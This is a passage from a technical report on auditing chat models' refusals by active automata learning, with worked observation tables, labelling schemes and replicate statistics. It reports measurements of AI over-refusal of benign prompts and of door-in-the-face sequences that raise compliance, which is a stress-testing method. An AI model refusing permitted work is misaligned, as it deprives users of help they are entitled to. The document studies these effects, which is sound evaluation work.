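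A grid of fixed classes grows quickly. Fourteen topics at three levels of severity make 42 classes. Distinguishing three languages, and whether a message has an official-sounding preface, makes 252. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning Through Alphabet Refinement* (Henry, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of current algorithms at a few hundred input and output symbols, and most of the systems it considers always give the same answer to the same input.

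The auditor therefore has to leave some distinctions out, and a quick test with single messages can show which ones matter. Jordan compared 88 pairs of requests that differed only in who would benefit. Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions with a socially useful purpose and 76.5% of the self-serving ones, so its input classes probably don't need to record the beneficiary. The rewriting test showed that the difference between explanations and usable material matters much more. A distinction that has little effect in single messages may still matter later in a conversation, but counterexamples could reveal that.

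A language model can also propose the classes or sort messages into them, as one did with agent actions in the study by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues. Jordan used models to decide whether each request was for something usable. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 refused prompts. In the benchmark experiment, which had 399 combinations, all borderline, two models from different companies agreed on only 75.9%. The judges differed as well as the prompts, so the lower figure doesn't prove that borderline prompts are harder to sort. The low agreement is still a concern, because much of a learner's work will involve such prompts.

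Models are also poor at predicting their own limits. When Jordan asked Opus 5 to write requests that it would find hard to answer, only 9 of 40 met the screening rule of at least one clear refusal in four attempts. After seeing examples that Opus 5 had refused or answered, GPT-5.6 sol wrote 40 requests, of which 28 met the rule. A class of "borderline requests" should therefore be built from observed replies rather than from the model's description of itself.

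The third option is a symbolic alphabet, which defines inputs by conditions instead of listing them. In *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata*, Irie, Waga and Suenaga (2025) label each transition with a predicate, such as "a number from 30 to 69". Suppose a judge model gave every user message a severity score from 0 to 100. A learned machine might then show that the chat model complies with messages scoring below 70 in the Open state, but only with those scoring below 30 in the Wary state.

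To find these thresholds, the algorithm first learns an ordinary Mealy machine for a few specific scores. It then extends each score to an interval, checks the result with an equivalence query, and adds scores when a counterexample shows that an interval is wrong. Irie and colleagues prove that a finite set of "essential" inputs is enough for the systems their method covers, even if infinitely many inputs are possible.

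The resulting conditions are easier to read than classes defined only by how their members behave after a witness. But if two messages both score 50 and the model answers only one of them, the learner faces the same contradiction as with g₁ and g₂. Predicates could combine severity with other attributes, such as whether the user wants something usable, if the mapper can measure each attribute reliably. For a first attempt, it seems safer to use a few fixed classes based on differences that someone has already measured, and to split a class when a counterexample requires it.

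### Labelling the replies

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to look for stock phrases at the start of the reply. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) defines the prefix refusal rate as the share of replies that begin with a phrase from a fixed list, and the classifier refusal rate as the share that a trained classifier labels as refusals.

The choice of method can change the measured refusal rate considerably. On Jordan's 7,664 benchmark prompts, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but two judge models that read the replies gave it 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which tends to refuse in a conversational tone, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate is therefore nearly five times Opus 5's under phrase matching, but less than twice as high under the judges.

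Some refusals contain no refusal phrase, so a phrase matcher would miss them. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a training set into a stock statement ("I can't help with that") and a reason, and trained models on the reasons alone. The models still withheld nearly all the harmful content that the test prompts asked for, but they did so by explaining what was wrong with the request.

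A judge model can consider the whole reply, but it needs rules. Jordan's judges label each reply "complied", "partial", "refused" or "clarify" based on what it provides. "Clarify" is for replies that ask a question the model needs answered first. Answering the same question from a different angle counts as compliance, but offering to do a different task counts as refusal.

Other schemes grade replies on a scale. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses five levels, from a direct answer (1) to a reply that also refuses safe, related requests or ends the conversation (5). *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a score from 0 to 100, with 50 for a partial or heavily hedged answer. A Mealy machine needs discrete labels, so an auditor would have to divide the 0 to 100 scale into bands, and trivial differences could change the label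 of a reply near a boundary.

The most detailed scheme is the taxonomy of Li and colleagues, which has three layers. The first records whether the reply complies fully, partly or not at all. The second records whether a reply that doesn't comply cites a lack of ability, the provider's policy, ethics or no reason. The third covers the wording, including whether the refusal is explicit and whether it includes any of 11 features, such as an apology or a safer alternative.

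The table shows how three of the schemes would treat the same kinds of reply, going by their definitions.

| Reply | Jordan | *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives part of what the user asked for | partial | level 2 | partial compliance |
| Declines but supplies a safer alternative | refused | level 2 | non-compliance, with alternative |
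| Declines without giving a reason | refused | level 3 | non-compliance, no reason |
| Declines and cites its guidelines | refused | level 4 | non-compliance, policy |
| Never appears because a filter blocked it | recorded separately | no level | outside the taxonomy |

The five-level scale puts a partial answer and a refusal with an alternative on the same level. That would be a poor choice for Opus 5, because it was far more likely to grant the smaller request after a partial answer than after an outright refusal. The distinction affects many replies, since Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals offered a safer alternative.

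Finer labels are not always worth having. Second-layer labels could test Jordan's idea that the ground for a refusal affects what the model does next, but they would add little information for models that nearly always give the same kind of reason, or none. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, and GPT-4o gave no reason in 92%. The third layer is also harder to label accurately. The judge model matched the human labels in 95% of cases for the action and 93.5% for the reason, but in only 80.5% for whether the reply recommended a more proper course of action.

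Four labels seem a sensible minimum: comply, partly comply, refuse and blocked. Filter blocks need their own label because, unlike a written refusal, a block may switch the model or force the caller to remove the last turn. If both shared a label, the same input and output could lead to different next states. Blocks are also easy to label reliably because no judge has to interpret them.

The mapper should also recognise technical failures. Some models spend part of their output allowance on hidden reasoning, and Jordan found that GPT-5 mini could return no visible text with an allowance below 2,048 tokens. Jordan treats a nearly empty reply that ran out of tokens as a failed call. Labelling it a refusal would mistake a token limit for unwillingness to answer.

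### How a wrong label becomes a false state

When deciding whether the model had complied with Jordan's verdict requests, the two judges agreed in 96.8% to 99.7% of conversations, depending on the model. Agreement was lower on the benchmark prompts, at 85.0% to 94.1%.

Raw agreement between judges can be high by chance when nearly all replies deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For GPT-5.6 sol on the benchmark prompts, the judges agreed in 86.1% of 36 conversations, but kappa was only 0.21, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement.

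Comparisons with human labels are more encouraging. Kim and Kim report a kappa of 0.81 between their judge and human labels on harmless prompts that look harmful. Li and colleagues report 0.857 for the action layer. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, most of them chosen because they seemed hard to judge. The two judges agreed on 89 of these replies, and Jordan's label matched theirs on 81 of the 89. Seven of the eight mismatches were in the same direction, with the judges labelling a reply as a refusal or a partial answer and Jordan labelling it as compliance.

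A judge model can also refuse to label a conversation. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), which is about detecting false statements rather than refusals, compared three judge models on 200 questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview skipped nearly 30% because its safety filter flagged them as sensitive, while the other two skipped only a few. In an audit of refusals, the missing labels would be concentrated on the topics that matter most, so the mapper should have a second judge available.

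Even an accurate judge makes mistakes over a long sequence. If each label is correct with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, all ten labels in a ten-turn conversation are correct only about 60% of the time. Replicates can deal with these errors, which are unlikely to recur at the same turn.

Errors that depend on the conversation are more dangerous. Suppose a model always answers g in full, but apologizes first if it has just refused h. A phrase matcher labels the reply to g as C in a fresh conversation but, because of the apology, as R after h. The learner then treats g as a distinguishing suffix and adds a state in which the model seems less willing to help. This state is an artifact of the labelling, but repeating the queries doesn't reveal the error because every replicate produces the same labels.

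Judge models reduce this risk but don't remove it. On the benchmark prompts, Jordan's judges disagreed about 18.3% of replies to direct requests and 11.1% of those that came after an earlier turn. The gap was larger for GPT-5 mini, at 32.0% for direct requests and 14.7% after a benign question. Jordan counts disputed replies as non-compliant. In the extreme case where all of them were actually compliant, this rule alone would have made GPT-5 mini look 17 points more willing to comply after a benign question than after a direct request. On the verdict requests, excluding disputed replies changed each estimate of the door-in-the-face effect by at most 1.6 points.

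An auditor can check for such artefacts by relabelling the stored replies under several rules and trusting only the states that appear under all of them. This needs no new queries to the model being tested. Jordan did something similar with five labelling rules. The direction of the effect was the same under all five rules for eight of the nine models, but it depended on the rule for Gemini 3 Flash, where the effect was close to zero.

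The labelling rule can determine which requests count as borderline. Among the benign and controversial prompts that GPT-5.6 sol had refused once, the share it sometimes answered when asked again ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how Jordan treated disputed replies.

### What the alphabet decides in advance

The learner and the refinement method detect only differences in output labels. Two messages stay in one class, and two histories stay in one state, unless some sequence produces different labels for them. The auditor should therefore choose the output labels first, based on what the audit is meant to find. For instance, detecting Fable 5's original hidden safeguard would have required a label for answer quality.

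The mapper's memory can also make a machine look simpler than the behaviour it describes. Aarts and colleagues cite a learned model of SIP, a protocol for setting up internet calls, that has 29 states and 17 variables. The variables hold numbers, text and other data, and without them the model would need an astronomical number of states. Similarly, a machine learned from a chat model might have only three states because the mapper stores every refused request. Anyone checking or using the machine also needs the mapper.

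Aarts and colleagues prove that if the learned machine includes everything the system does at the level of symbols, then the machine combined with the mapper includes everything the real system does. The combination may also include behaviour that the real system never shows. A correct machine could therefore support the claim that the model never complies with any message in class h, but not that every sequence the machine allows can occur. For a chat model, even the first claim would depend on tests that can't cover every sequence.

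Leaving out an input class can remove states from the learned model. In the invented example, an auditor interested only in risky requests might drop benign messages and keep g and h. Wary and Locked would then both refuse every input, so the auditor could not distinguish them with any sequence of g and h. The learner would report two states, which is correct for those inputs, but the auditor would not find out that a second disallowed request locks the conversation permanently.

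## The learning algorithm, step by step

Once an auditor has fixed the input classes and output labels, the learning algorithm determines which conversations to run. Angluin's algorithm, L\*, comes from *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). The original version learned from yes-or-no answers, and Mascherbauer and Aichernig note that researchers later adapted it to Mealy machines. Newer algorithms need fewer queries but follow the same plan. The invented example with the states Open, Wary and Locked is small enough that a reader can check every query by hand, provided the system always gives the same reply to the same conversation.

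### The observation table

L\* keeps its results in an observation table. Each row stands for a history, or prefix, and each column for a suffix that the tester sends after it. Each cell contains the output label of the last reply. In the Mealy version, the first suffixes are the single inputs, here b, g and h.

The upper part of the table has one history for each state found so far. At the start, this is only the empty history, ε, which means a fresh conversation. The lower part contains each upper history extended by each possible input, so that the learner can determine which state each input leads to.

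| Part | History | b | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | C | C | R |
| Lower | b | C | C | R |
| Lower | g | C | C | R |
| Lower | h | C | R | R |

Histories with different rows must lead to different states. If two histories have equal rows, the learner treats them as leading to the same state until an added suffix makes their rows differ.

A table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. This one is not closed, because no upper row matches the row for h. The learner therefore moves h to the upper part as a second state and adds its three extensions to the lower part.

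| Part | History | b | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | C | C | R |
| Upper | h | C | R | R |
| Lower | b | C | C | R |
| Lower | g | C | C | R |
| Lower | hb | C | C | R |
| Lower | hg | C | R | R |
| Lower | hh | C | R | R |

The table is now closed, so the learner can build a hypothesis with one state for each upper row. The cells under b, g and h give the outputs. To find the next state, the learner looks up the row for the extended history and finds the upper row that matches it. The row for hb equals the row for ε, so a benign message leads from the second state back to the start. The rows for hg and hh equal the row for h, so a borderline or disallowed request leaves the machine in the second state. This hypothesis has two states because it merges Wary with Locked.

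### From a counterexample to a new suffix

The learner now submits the hypothesis as an equivalence query. Suppose testing finds the counterexample hhbg. The system outputs R R C R, while the hypothesis predicts R R C C.

Only the last label is wrong, but the hypothesis moved to the wrong state earlier. *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1993) gives a method for finding where this happened. The learner replaces an initial part of the counterexample with the upper history for the state the hypothesis reaches at that point, then sends the resulting sequence to the real system.

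| Beginning replaced | Replacement | Sequence sent | Last label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | hhbg | R |
| h | h | hhbg | R |
| hh | h | hbg | C |
| hhb | ε | g | C |

Replacing hh with h before the suffix bg changes the label from R to C. The hypothesis treats hh and h as the same state, so the learner adds bg to the table as a new column to distinguish them.

Such a change must always exist, because the first line of the analysis has the system's real answer, the last line has the label that the hypothesis predicts, and in a counterexample these differ. *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* reduces the task to finding two unequal neighbours in a sequence of zeros and ones that starts with 0 and ends with 1. Binary search finds them with a number of queries that grows logarithmically with the counterexample's length, so about six are enough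 for 64 turns. In the example, the learner needs no new queries, because the test supplied the answer for hhbg and the table already contains those for hbg and g.

With the new column, the row for hh becomes C R R R and the row for h becomes C R R C, so the table is no longer closed. The learner moves hh to the upper part and adds hhb, hhg and hhh below, which gives the final table.

| Part | History | b | g | h | bg | State |
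|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | C | C | R | C | Open |
| Upper | h | C | R | R | C | Wary |
| Upper | hh | C | R | R | R | Locked |
| Lower | b | C | C | R | C | Open |
| Lower | g | C | C | R | C | Open |
| Lower | hb | C | C | R | C | Open |
| Lower | hg | C | R | R | C | Wary |
| Lower | hhb | C | R | R | R | Locked |
| Lower | hhg | C | R | R | R | Locked |
| Lower | hhh | C | R | R | R | Locked |

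The new hypothesis is the correct three-state machine, so the second equivalence query finds no counterexample.

Angluin's original method instead adds every prefix of the counterexample hhbg to the upper part of the table, which can then contain equal rows. The learner therefore also has to check consistency, which means that if two upper histories have equal rows, their extensions by the same input must have equal rows too. Here h and hh fail the check because hb and hhb differ under g. This again produces the suffix bg, but the final table has 16 rows and 64 cells instead of 10 rows and 40 cells.

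### What the table costs

In the best case, 21 conversations with a total of 73 user messages fill all 40 cells, because three sequences occur twice and a long conversation also provides the labels for its own beginnings. A tester with API access can reduce the total to 37 model replies by copying a stored transcript and continuing it in several ways. If the replies are random, though, all the continuations share whichever replies happened to be in the stored part.

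For the general case, let *n* be the number of states in the smallest correct machine, *l* the number of inputs and *m* the length of the longest counterexample. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford derive a bound on output queries for yes-or-no systems from the size of the table, which has at most *n* upper rows, *ln* lower rows and *n* columns. Each counterexample takes about log *m* more queries, so the bound is on the order of *ln*² + *n* log *m*. The learner needs at most *n* equivalence queries, since every counterexample reveals at least one new state.

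The Mealy table above can exceed this bound because it starts with *l* columns. It has *ln* + 1 rows and up to *l* + *n* − 1 columns, so its size also depends on *l*². Filling it therefore requires many queries when a machine has few states but many inputs, as a readable model of refusals probably would. For the grid of 42 input classes for topic and severity, and a chat model with five states, the table would need 211 rows and at least 42 columns. Filling it would take 8,652 conversations, even with shared beginnings.

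Most of those queries would be wasted. In the example's final table, the columns for b and h are the same in every row. Their cells in the upper part give the machine's outputs, but their 14 cells in the lower part contribute nothing.

Conversation length also matters, because the total text sent to a stateless API grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

### Discrimination trees and apartness

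TTT, a later algorithm, replaces the table with a discrimination tree, in which each branching point has a suffix and each leaf is a state. In the example, the first branching point would have the suffix g. A history that gets C when followed by g belongs to Open. One that gets R is tested again with the suffix bg, where C means Wary and R means Locked. Placing the seven lower histories this way takes 11 queries, whereas their rows in the table have 28 cells. *LearnLib*, by Frohme, Howar and Steffen, describes the principle as keeping the sets of histories and suffixes free of redundancy. It recommends TTT for very long counterexamples, such as those from monitoring a running system for days.

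L# goes further and keeps no table or separate tree of suffixes. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, store every observed conversation in one observation tree, which branches wherever two conversations diverge. Two histories are "apart" if the tree already contains a suffix that draws different outputs after them. Histories that are all apart from one another form the basis and become the states. The histories one input beyond the basis form the frontier. The algorithm applies four rules:

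1. If a frontier history is apart from every basis history, move it to the basis.
2. If a basis history lacks an answer for some input, ask for it.
3. If a frontier history could still match two basis histories, send the suffix that separates those two.
4. When every frontier history has a possible match, build a hypothesis and test it.

The third rule saves the most queries, because any answer to its query rules out at least one of the two matches. In the example, L# can finish with 15 output queries, but its first hypothesis has only one state, so it needs an extra counterexample, such as hg. L\* avoided that step by starting with every input as a suffix.

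With L#, the tester can also choose each message based on the previous reply. To find which state a history leads to in the example, the tester sends g and stops if the answer is C, since the state must be Open. If the answer is R, the tester sends b and then g, and the last label shows whether the state was Wary or Locked. Each history needs only one conversation because g never changes the state. Real chat models may lack such a message, but the approach suits them because the tester sees every reply before sending the next message.

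Vaandrager and colleagues prove that L# meets the bound of *ln*² + *n* log *m* for Mealy machines. In practice, on models of SSH, TCP, TLS and bank cards with up to 66 states, it needed far fewer output queries, between *ln* and 4*ln*. If that range also held for the chat model with 42 input classes and five states, learning would take 210 to 840 queries instead of more than 8,600. But these figures exclude the tests that stand in for equivalence queries. When Vaandrager and colleagues included them, L#, TTT and two other algorithms all needed about the same number of messages, because most of the messages were for testing. For an audit, replacing the wide table is worthwhile, but the choice between TTT and L# probably matters less than the choice of tests.

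### Using what the auditor already knows

Fica and Otop let the learner use rules about the system to answer some queries itself. Each rule identifies two input sequences that have the same effect. For example, closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once. If the auditor of the invented system knew that a borderline request never changes the state, the rows for g, hg and hhg would follow from those for ε, h and hh, so the learner could fill 12 of the 40 cells without querying the system.

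An audit of a real chat model is meant to discover rules like that one, and Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the right machine. Rules are safer when they describe documented product behaviour. For instance, selecting Fable twice in a row in Anthropic's model-switching system should have the same effect as selecting it once.

*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* instead uses the fact that, in many protocols, every message after a fatal error produces another error. The learner can therefore end each conversation at the first error. This reduced the number of interactions in the paper's experiments, by orders of magnitude when the researchers also knew in advance which sequences cause errors. A filter block might count as a fatal error if all further messages were blocked until the user removed the offending turn. An ordinary refusal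 would not, and neither would the Locked state, in which the model still answers benign messages.

### Available software

An auditor can use LearnLib, an open-source Java library that includes L\*, TTT and L#, among other algorithms, instead of programming them. The auditor supplies the input symbols and a connection to the system. LearnLib can store earlier answers to avoid repeating queries, and can send several queries at once to separate copies of the system. For a chat model, these copies would be separate conversations.

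Frohme and colleagues know of only one other tool under active development, a Python library called AALpy. Both libraries offer Mealy machine learners, so most of the new work for a chat model would be on the mapper and the tests. The store of earlier answers needs care if the model samples its replies, because it would return the first reply to a query every time that query is repeated.

### Assumptions that a chat model breaks

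The guarantees above rest on three assumptions, the first of which is determinism. Suppose the conversation bbg, which fills the cell for history b and suffix bg, ends in R instead of C. The row for b becomes C C R R, which matches no upper row, so L\* adds a fourth state and 12 more cells to fill. L# is just as vulnerable, because two histories that are apart stay apart regardless of the results of later conversations. Repeating queries is the obvious remedy, but the algorithms don't include it.

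They also assume that the correct machine is finite. To prove that L# terminates, Vaandrager and colleagues define a progress measure that increases with every rule application and cannot exceed ½*n*(*n* + 1) + *ln* + (*n* − 1)(*ln* + 1), which is 35 for the example. If the chat model's willingness drifts continuously, neither *n* nor the measure has a limit, so the learner may keep adding states as long as the tests produce counterexamples. An auditor can still stop early, because L# can build a hypothesis at almost any point. If the answers are reliable, each pair of states in that hypothesis has a suffix that proves they differ, but the transitions between states may be wrong.

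The third assumption is that the teacher answers equivalence queries correctly. If the tests miss hhbg, the run ends with the two-state machine. Something similar seems to have happened in the experiments in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026). For one industrial program, an older algorithm returned a four-state machine, while theirs, which should find the smallest, returned one with six states. Laumen and colleagues attribute such cases to random tests that missed a counterexample, so the teacher wrongly accepted a smaller machine.

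### Queries without an answer

Ordinary learners also require an answer to every output query. A chat audit will have gaps, because judges disagree on some labels, the auditor may skip some sequences, and the mapper returns "undefined" for some inputs. If the learner treats "undefined" as an ordinary output label, it will assign two histories to different states merely because a message was impossible after one of them.

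Two papers from 2026 study teachers that leave some queries unanswered. Both concern yes-or-no systems rather than Mealy machines, and neither involves chat models. Their learners look for any machine that agrees with all the available answers, so several machines may be acceptable. Finding the smallest is computationally hard, because deciding whether a machine with a given number of states can accept every required sequence and reject every forbidden one is NP-hard, even when ordinary automata describe both sets of sequences.

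Laumen and colleagues extend L# to this setting. Their algorithm stores the answers in an observation tree and uses a constraint solver to look for a machine with *n* states that fits them. If none exists, it increases *n* by one. Otherwise, it submits the machine to the teacher, which either accepts it or returns a counterexample whose correct answer is known.

They also drop L#'s requirement that the basis contain every prefix of each history in it. The three-state example shows why this helps. If hbg has no answer, the suffix bg can no longer separate h from hh. But hg leads to Wary, as h does, and hgbg ends in C, so the learner can use hg to represent Wary even if h is not in the basis.

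The algorithm solved 1,805 of 1,900 benchmark problems within 200 seconds each, compared with 1,073 for an earlier algorithm by Moeller and colleagues. The problems came from random machines with two inputs and 4 to 23 states. The number of output queries can grow exponentially in the worst case, but the solver took over 95% of the running time on most problems. In an audit, the queries would take most of the time, since replies are slow and costly and the solver has only a small machine to find.

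Gaps can be useful if the auditor chooses them. Laumen and colleagues describe an online store that crashes when a customer adds an item twice and then removes it. A machine that accepts exactly the crashing sequences needs 20 states, partly because it has to keep track of logins. When the teacher gave no answer for invalid sequences, the learner found a much smaller machine for the bug. An auditor interested in one kind of refusal might similarly have the teacher give no answer for other conversations.

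*Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) extends L\* instead. Its solver fills the table's empty cells so that the table gives a valid machine. Cells that describe the same conversation must get the same value. In the example, history h with suffix bg and history hb with suffix g both describe hbg, so the solver's guess for hbg has to fit both rows.

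Missing answers also make counterexamples harder to analyze. Without an answer for hbg, the four results above would be R, R, unknown and C. The label changes somewhere between the second and fourth results, but the exact position is unclear. Stan and colleagues therefore add the suffixes for the whole interval, here bg and g. Binary search no longer works reliably, so the number of queries needed to find such an interval can grow linearly with the length of the counterexample instead of logarithmically.

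Stan and colleagues' algorithm solved 98% of a set of problems from the same benchmark family, with ten minutes allowed for each, and the tool by Moeller and colleagues solved 96%. The new algorithm's advantage over the earlier one in the share of problems solved is therefore much smaller than in the first paper. The new algorithm was still faster, averaging 6 seconds compared with 24.

Their teacher can also supply partial information of the form "if the system accepts this sequence, it accepts that one too". With this information, the learner solved 23 of 28 verification problems, compared with 17 when the teacher replaced every open answer with no and 18 when it replaced them with yes. This is a reason not to label every disputed reply as a refusal just to complete the table, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of leaving gaps open from that of the extra information.

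An important difference from a chat audit is that these benchmarks accept any behaviour where the teacher gives no answer. A chat model has a definite behaviour, or at least a definite probability of each behaviour, even in a conversation that nobody ran or labelled. The solver's choice for that cell is therefore only a guess, and an auditor who publishes the machine should mark the transitions that depend on it.

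## Answers that vary from one run to the next

A chat model may answer the same query differently from one run to the next. In the three-state example, one stray R in the row for b made L\* add a false state. Repeating each query and working with the frequencies of the answers deals with only one of the four kinds of variation in an audit.

Sampling is the familiar source of variation, and it changes some models' replies more than others'. Jordan ran every model at its provider's default settings and compared pairs of final replies to the same request after the same kind of history. The two replies were exactly identical in 23.3% of pairs on GPT-5.6 sol, 6.9% on GPT-5 mini, and less than 0.7% on the other seven models.

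Labelling errors can recur on every run, as when a phrase matcher labels an apology as a refusal. The model's earlier replies also differ between runs, so two conversations with the same user messages may have different histories by the third turn. The provider may also update the model during the audit.

| Source of variation | Effect of repeating the query | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | the average settles down | enough replicates |
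| Recurring label errors | the error recurs | other judges, human labels, tests that allow for errors |
| Different earlier replies | the average covers several situations | making the reply part of the history |
| Model updates | the average mixes two models | fixed versions, random query order |

### Live and scripted histories

In a live history, the model writes every earlier reply. In a scripted history, the tester supplies those replies, which a stateless API permits.

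Because all of Jordan's histories were live, Opus 5 had refused the large request outright in some conversations and partially answered it in others. The 65.8% compliance rate averages over both kinds and is not the chance of compliance in any single conversation.

A live history measures what a user who sends these messages can expect, averaged over the replies the model might give along the way. It can also support fair comparisons. Jordan used each of the 60 large requests to open ten conversations that continued with the matching small request and ten that continued with an unrelated one. The first replies in both groups therefore came from the same distribution, and Opus 5 declined the large request at almost the same rate in each (82.7% and 81.0%).

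A scripted history measures the response to one particular transcript. It avoids a selection problem because every request follows the same refusal, including requests that the model would normally have half-answered. Jordan proposes testing the offers that often end a refusal in this way, by inserting the same refusal with and without the offer and comparing what happens next. The drawback is that the model might never have written the scripted reply, so the result may describe a conversation that no user will have.

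Whether the earlier turns are scripted or live may matter a good deal. Jordan cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues on the same fixed version of GPT-5 mini, in which a scripted history of earlier compliance raised the share of requests not refused from 32.7% to 65.8%. Jordan's live sequence, a large request followed by a smaller one, raised compliance by 5.2 points, which could be chance. But the model had agreed to something in the scripted history and had usually declined in the live one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scripting.

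Live histories, in which the model itself wrote the earlier replies, are the natural default for output queries because a Mealy machine's inputs are only the user messages. Continuing a stored live transcript requires generating fewer replies, but ten continuations of one refusal give little information about how the model continues after other refusals.

### How many replicates a cell needs

Suppose the true compliance rate in a cell of the observation table is *p*, and the tester observes the rate *p̂* in *n* independent replicates. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

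P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²)

To keep this chance below δ, the tester needs *n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2*t*²). To tell two rates apart, the tester can set *t* to half the gap between them. If each estimate is within *t* of its true rate, both fall on the correct side of the midpoint.

Opus 5's rate for the small request differs by 36.5 points between a fresh conversation and one where the larger version came first, so *t* is 0.1825. With δ = 0.05, each cell needs 56 replicates. A gap of 5 points needs 2,952, because halving the gap quadruples the number. An auditor can therefore realistically look for large effects of history across a whole table, but for small ones only in a few chosen cells.

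At 56 replicates per cell, the 40-cell table from the three-state example requires 2,240 conversations if each conversation fills one cell. If the earlier replies in a long conversation are also used to label the shorter sequences it begins with, running 21 sequences 56 times each is enough, for a total of 1,176 conversations and 4,088 user messages.

The 5% risk applies to each cell separately, so up to two of the 40 estimates could be expected to miss. Dividing δ by 40 keeps the risk of any miss in the table below 5%. This raises the number of replicates per cell only to 111, and the total to 4,440 conversations, because δ enters the formula through a logarithm. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the worst case, a rate near 50%, so cells where the model nearly always refuses need fewer replicates than the formula gives.

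If an input class contains many messages, it is better to query many of them than to repeat one many times. On eight of the nine models, Jordan attributes 74% to 95% of the variance in the effect across requests to real differences between the requests rather than to sampling. For Opus 5, the margin of error on the effect would have been 19.4 points with ten replicates of each of ten requests (100 conversations), but only 12.9 points with one replicate of each of the 60 requests (60 conversations).

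The mapper should draw a new message from the class for each repeated run. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the class's average refusal rate, but the class may still contain two groups of messages that behave differently. The tester should record which message produced each reply so that the class can be split later.

A rate also tends to look more unusual in the data where it was first noticed than in new data. Jordan selected benchmark prompts for their mixed results. On these prompts, the models complied in 42.3% of the screening runs but in only 23.1% of fresh conversations, a drop Jordan attributes to the selection. Before adding a state because of one surprising cell, a learner should measure that cell again with new replicates.

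### Why "nearly equal" does not define a state

When rates are estimated, two histories will almost never have exactly equal rows. They can instead be merged if their rates differ by no more than some tolerance, but this kind of matching may not be transitive, since A can match B and B can match C without A matching C. States have to be equivalence classes, which require transitivity.

Opus 5's rates for the small request are 10.8% after a benign question, 29.3% in a fresh conversation, 44.0% after an unrelated large request and 65.8% after the larger version. With a tolerance of 22 points, each rate matches its neighbours, but the lowest and highest are 55 points apart. A learner that starts from the lowest rate merges 10.8% with 29.3% and 44.0% with 65.8%, which gives two states. A learner that first merges the closest pair, 29.3% and 44.0%, must leave the other two separate, which gives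 three. If the learner adds a history to a group whenever it matches at least one member, all four form one state.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, study this problem for automata in which each state has a probability distribution over the next symbol. In one of their examples, a system produces a certain symbol with probability 0.4 after some histories and 0.6 after others, in a pattern that never settles into a cycle. With a tolerance of 0.15, infinitely many of its histories all differ from one another. A one-state machine that always gives the symbol probability 0.5 is still never more than 0.1 away from the system, so close predictions do not show how many states a system has.

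*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) solves this by comparing distributions with a transitive rule, so the order of merging doesn't matter. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal bins and treats two probabilities as equal if they fall into the same bin. With five 20-point bins, Opus 5's four rates fall into four different bins. With four 25-point bins, 29.3% and 44.0% share a bin, which leaves three states.

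QuaNT, the algorithm that Mayr and colleagues built on this rule, always terminates with a machine whose probabilities fall in the same bins as the target's. On random machines with around 300 states, it was about 60 times faster than a learner that used a tolerance, and both learners scored perfectly on the test sequences. QuaNT was slower only when the states shared two distributions.

QuaNT gets exact probabilities from its teacher, whereas an auditor who sees only text has to estimate them, and a rate near a bin edge takes many replicates to place. With three bins, 65.8% lies less than one point below the edge at 66.7%, and the auditor would need about 24,600 replicates to place it correctly with 95% confidence. With five bins, 44.0% is four points from an edge and needs 1,153 replicates. Five bins also separate 39% from 41% while merging 21% with 39%. Binning makes the result reproducible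 once the rates are known, but the auditor still has to choose the edges. A sensible check is to shift the edges slightly and see which states remain.

### Majority votes and errors that persist

The simplest remedy is to keep the ordinary learner but send each query *n* times and enter the most frequent label in the table. If the correct label has probability *p* above one half, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the most frequent label is wrong to exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²). For *p* = 0.7, sending each query 38 times brings this bound below 5%.

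Majority voting works well when the system has one true answer and the errors around it are random. But a compliance rate of 30% is a property of the model, and a majority vote reduces it to R. On six of Jordan's nine models, compliance with the small request stayed below 50% after all four histories, so a learner that used majority votes would find no difference between the histories. One of the six is Haiku 4.5, whose compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3% after a benign question.

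Voting also fails when the most frequent label is wrong. *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning* (Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez, 2024) studies this problem with a language model as the teacher. The learner tries to identify a simple formal language, such as all strings with an even number of a's, and the model labels each string as inside or outside it. This "probabilistic teacher" may answer these membership queries incorrectly, and the errors persist when the learner repeats a query, but its counterexamples are always correct.

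In a chat audit, the language model is the system under study rather than the teacher, so there is no separate truth against which its replies could be wrong. The judge that labels the replies is more like a teacher that gives wrong answers, because it can mislabel the same kind of reply every time.

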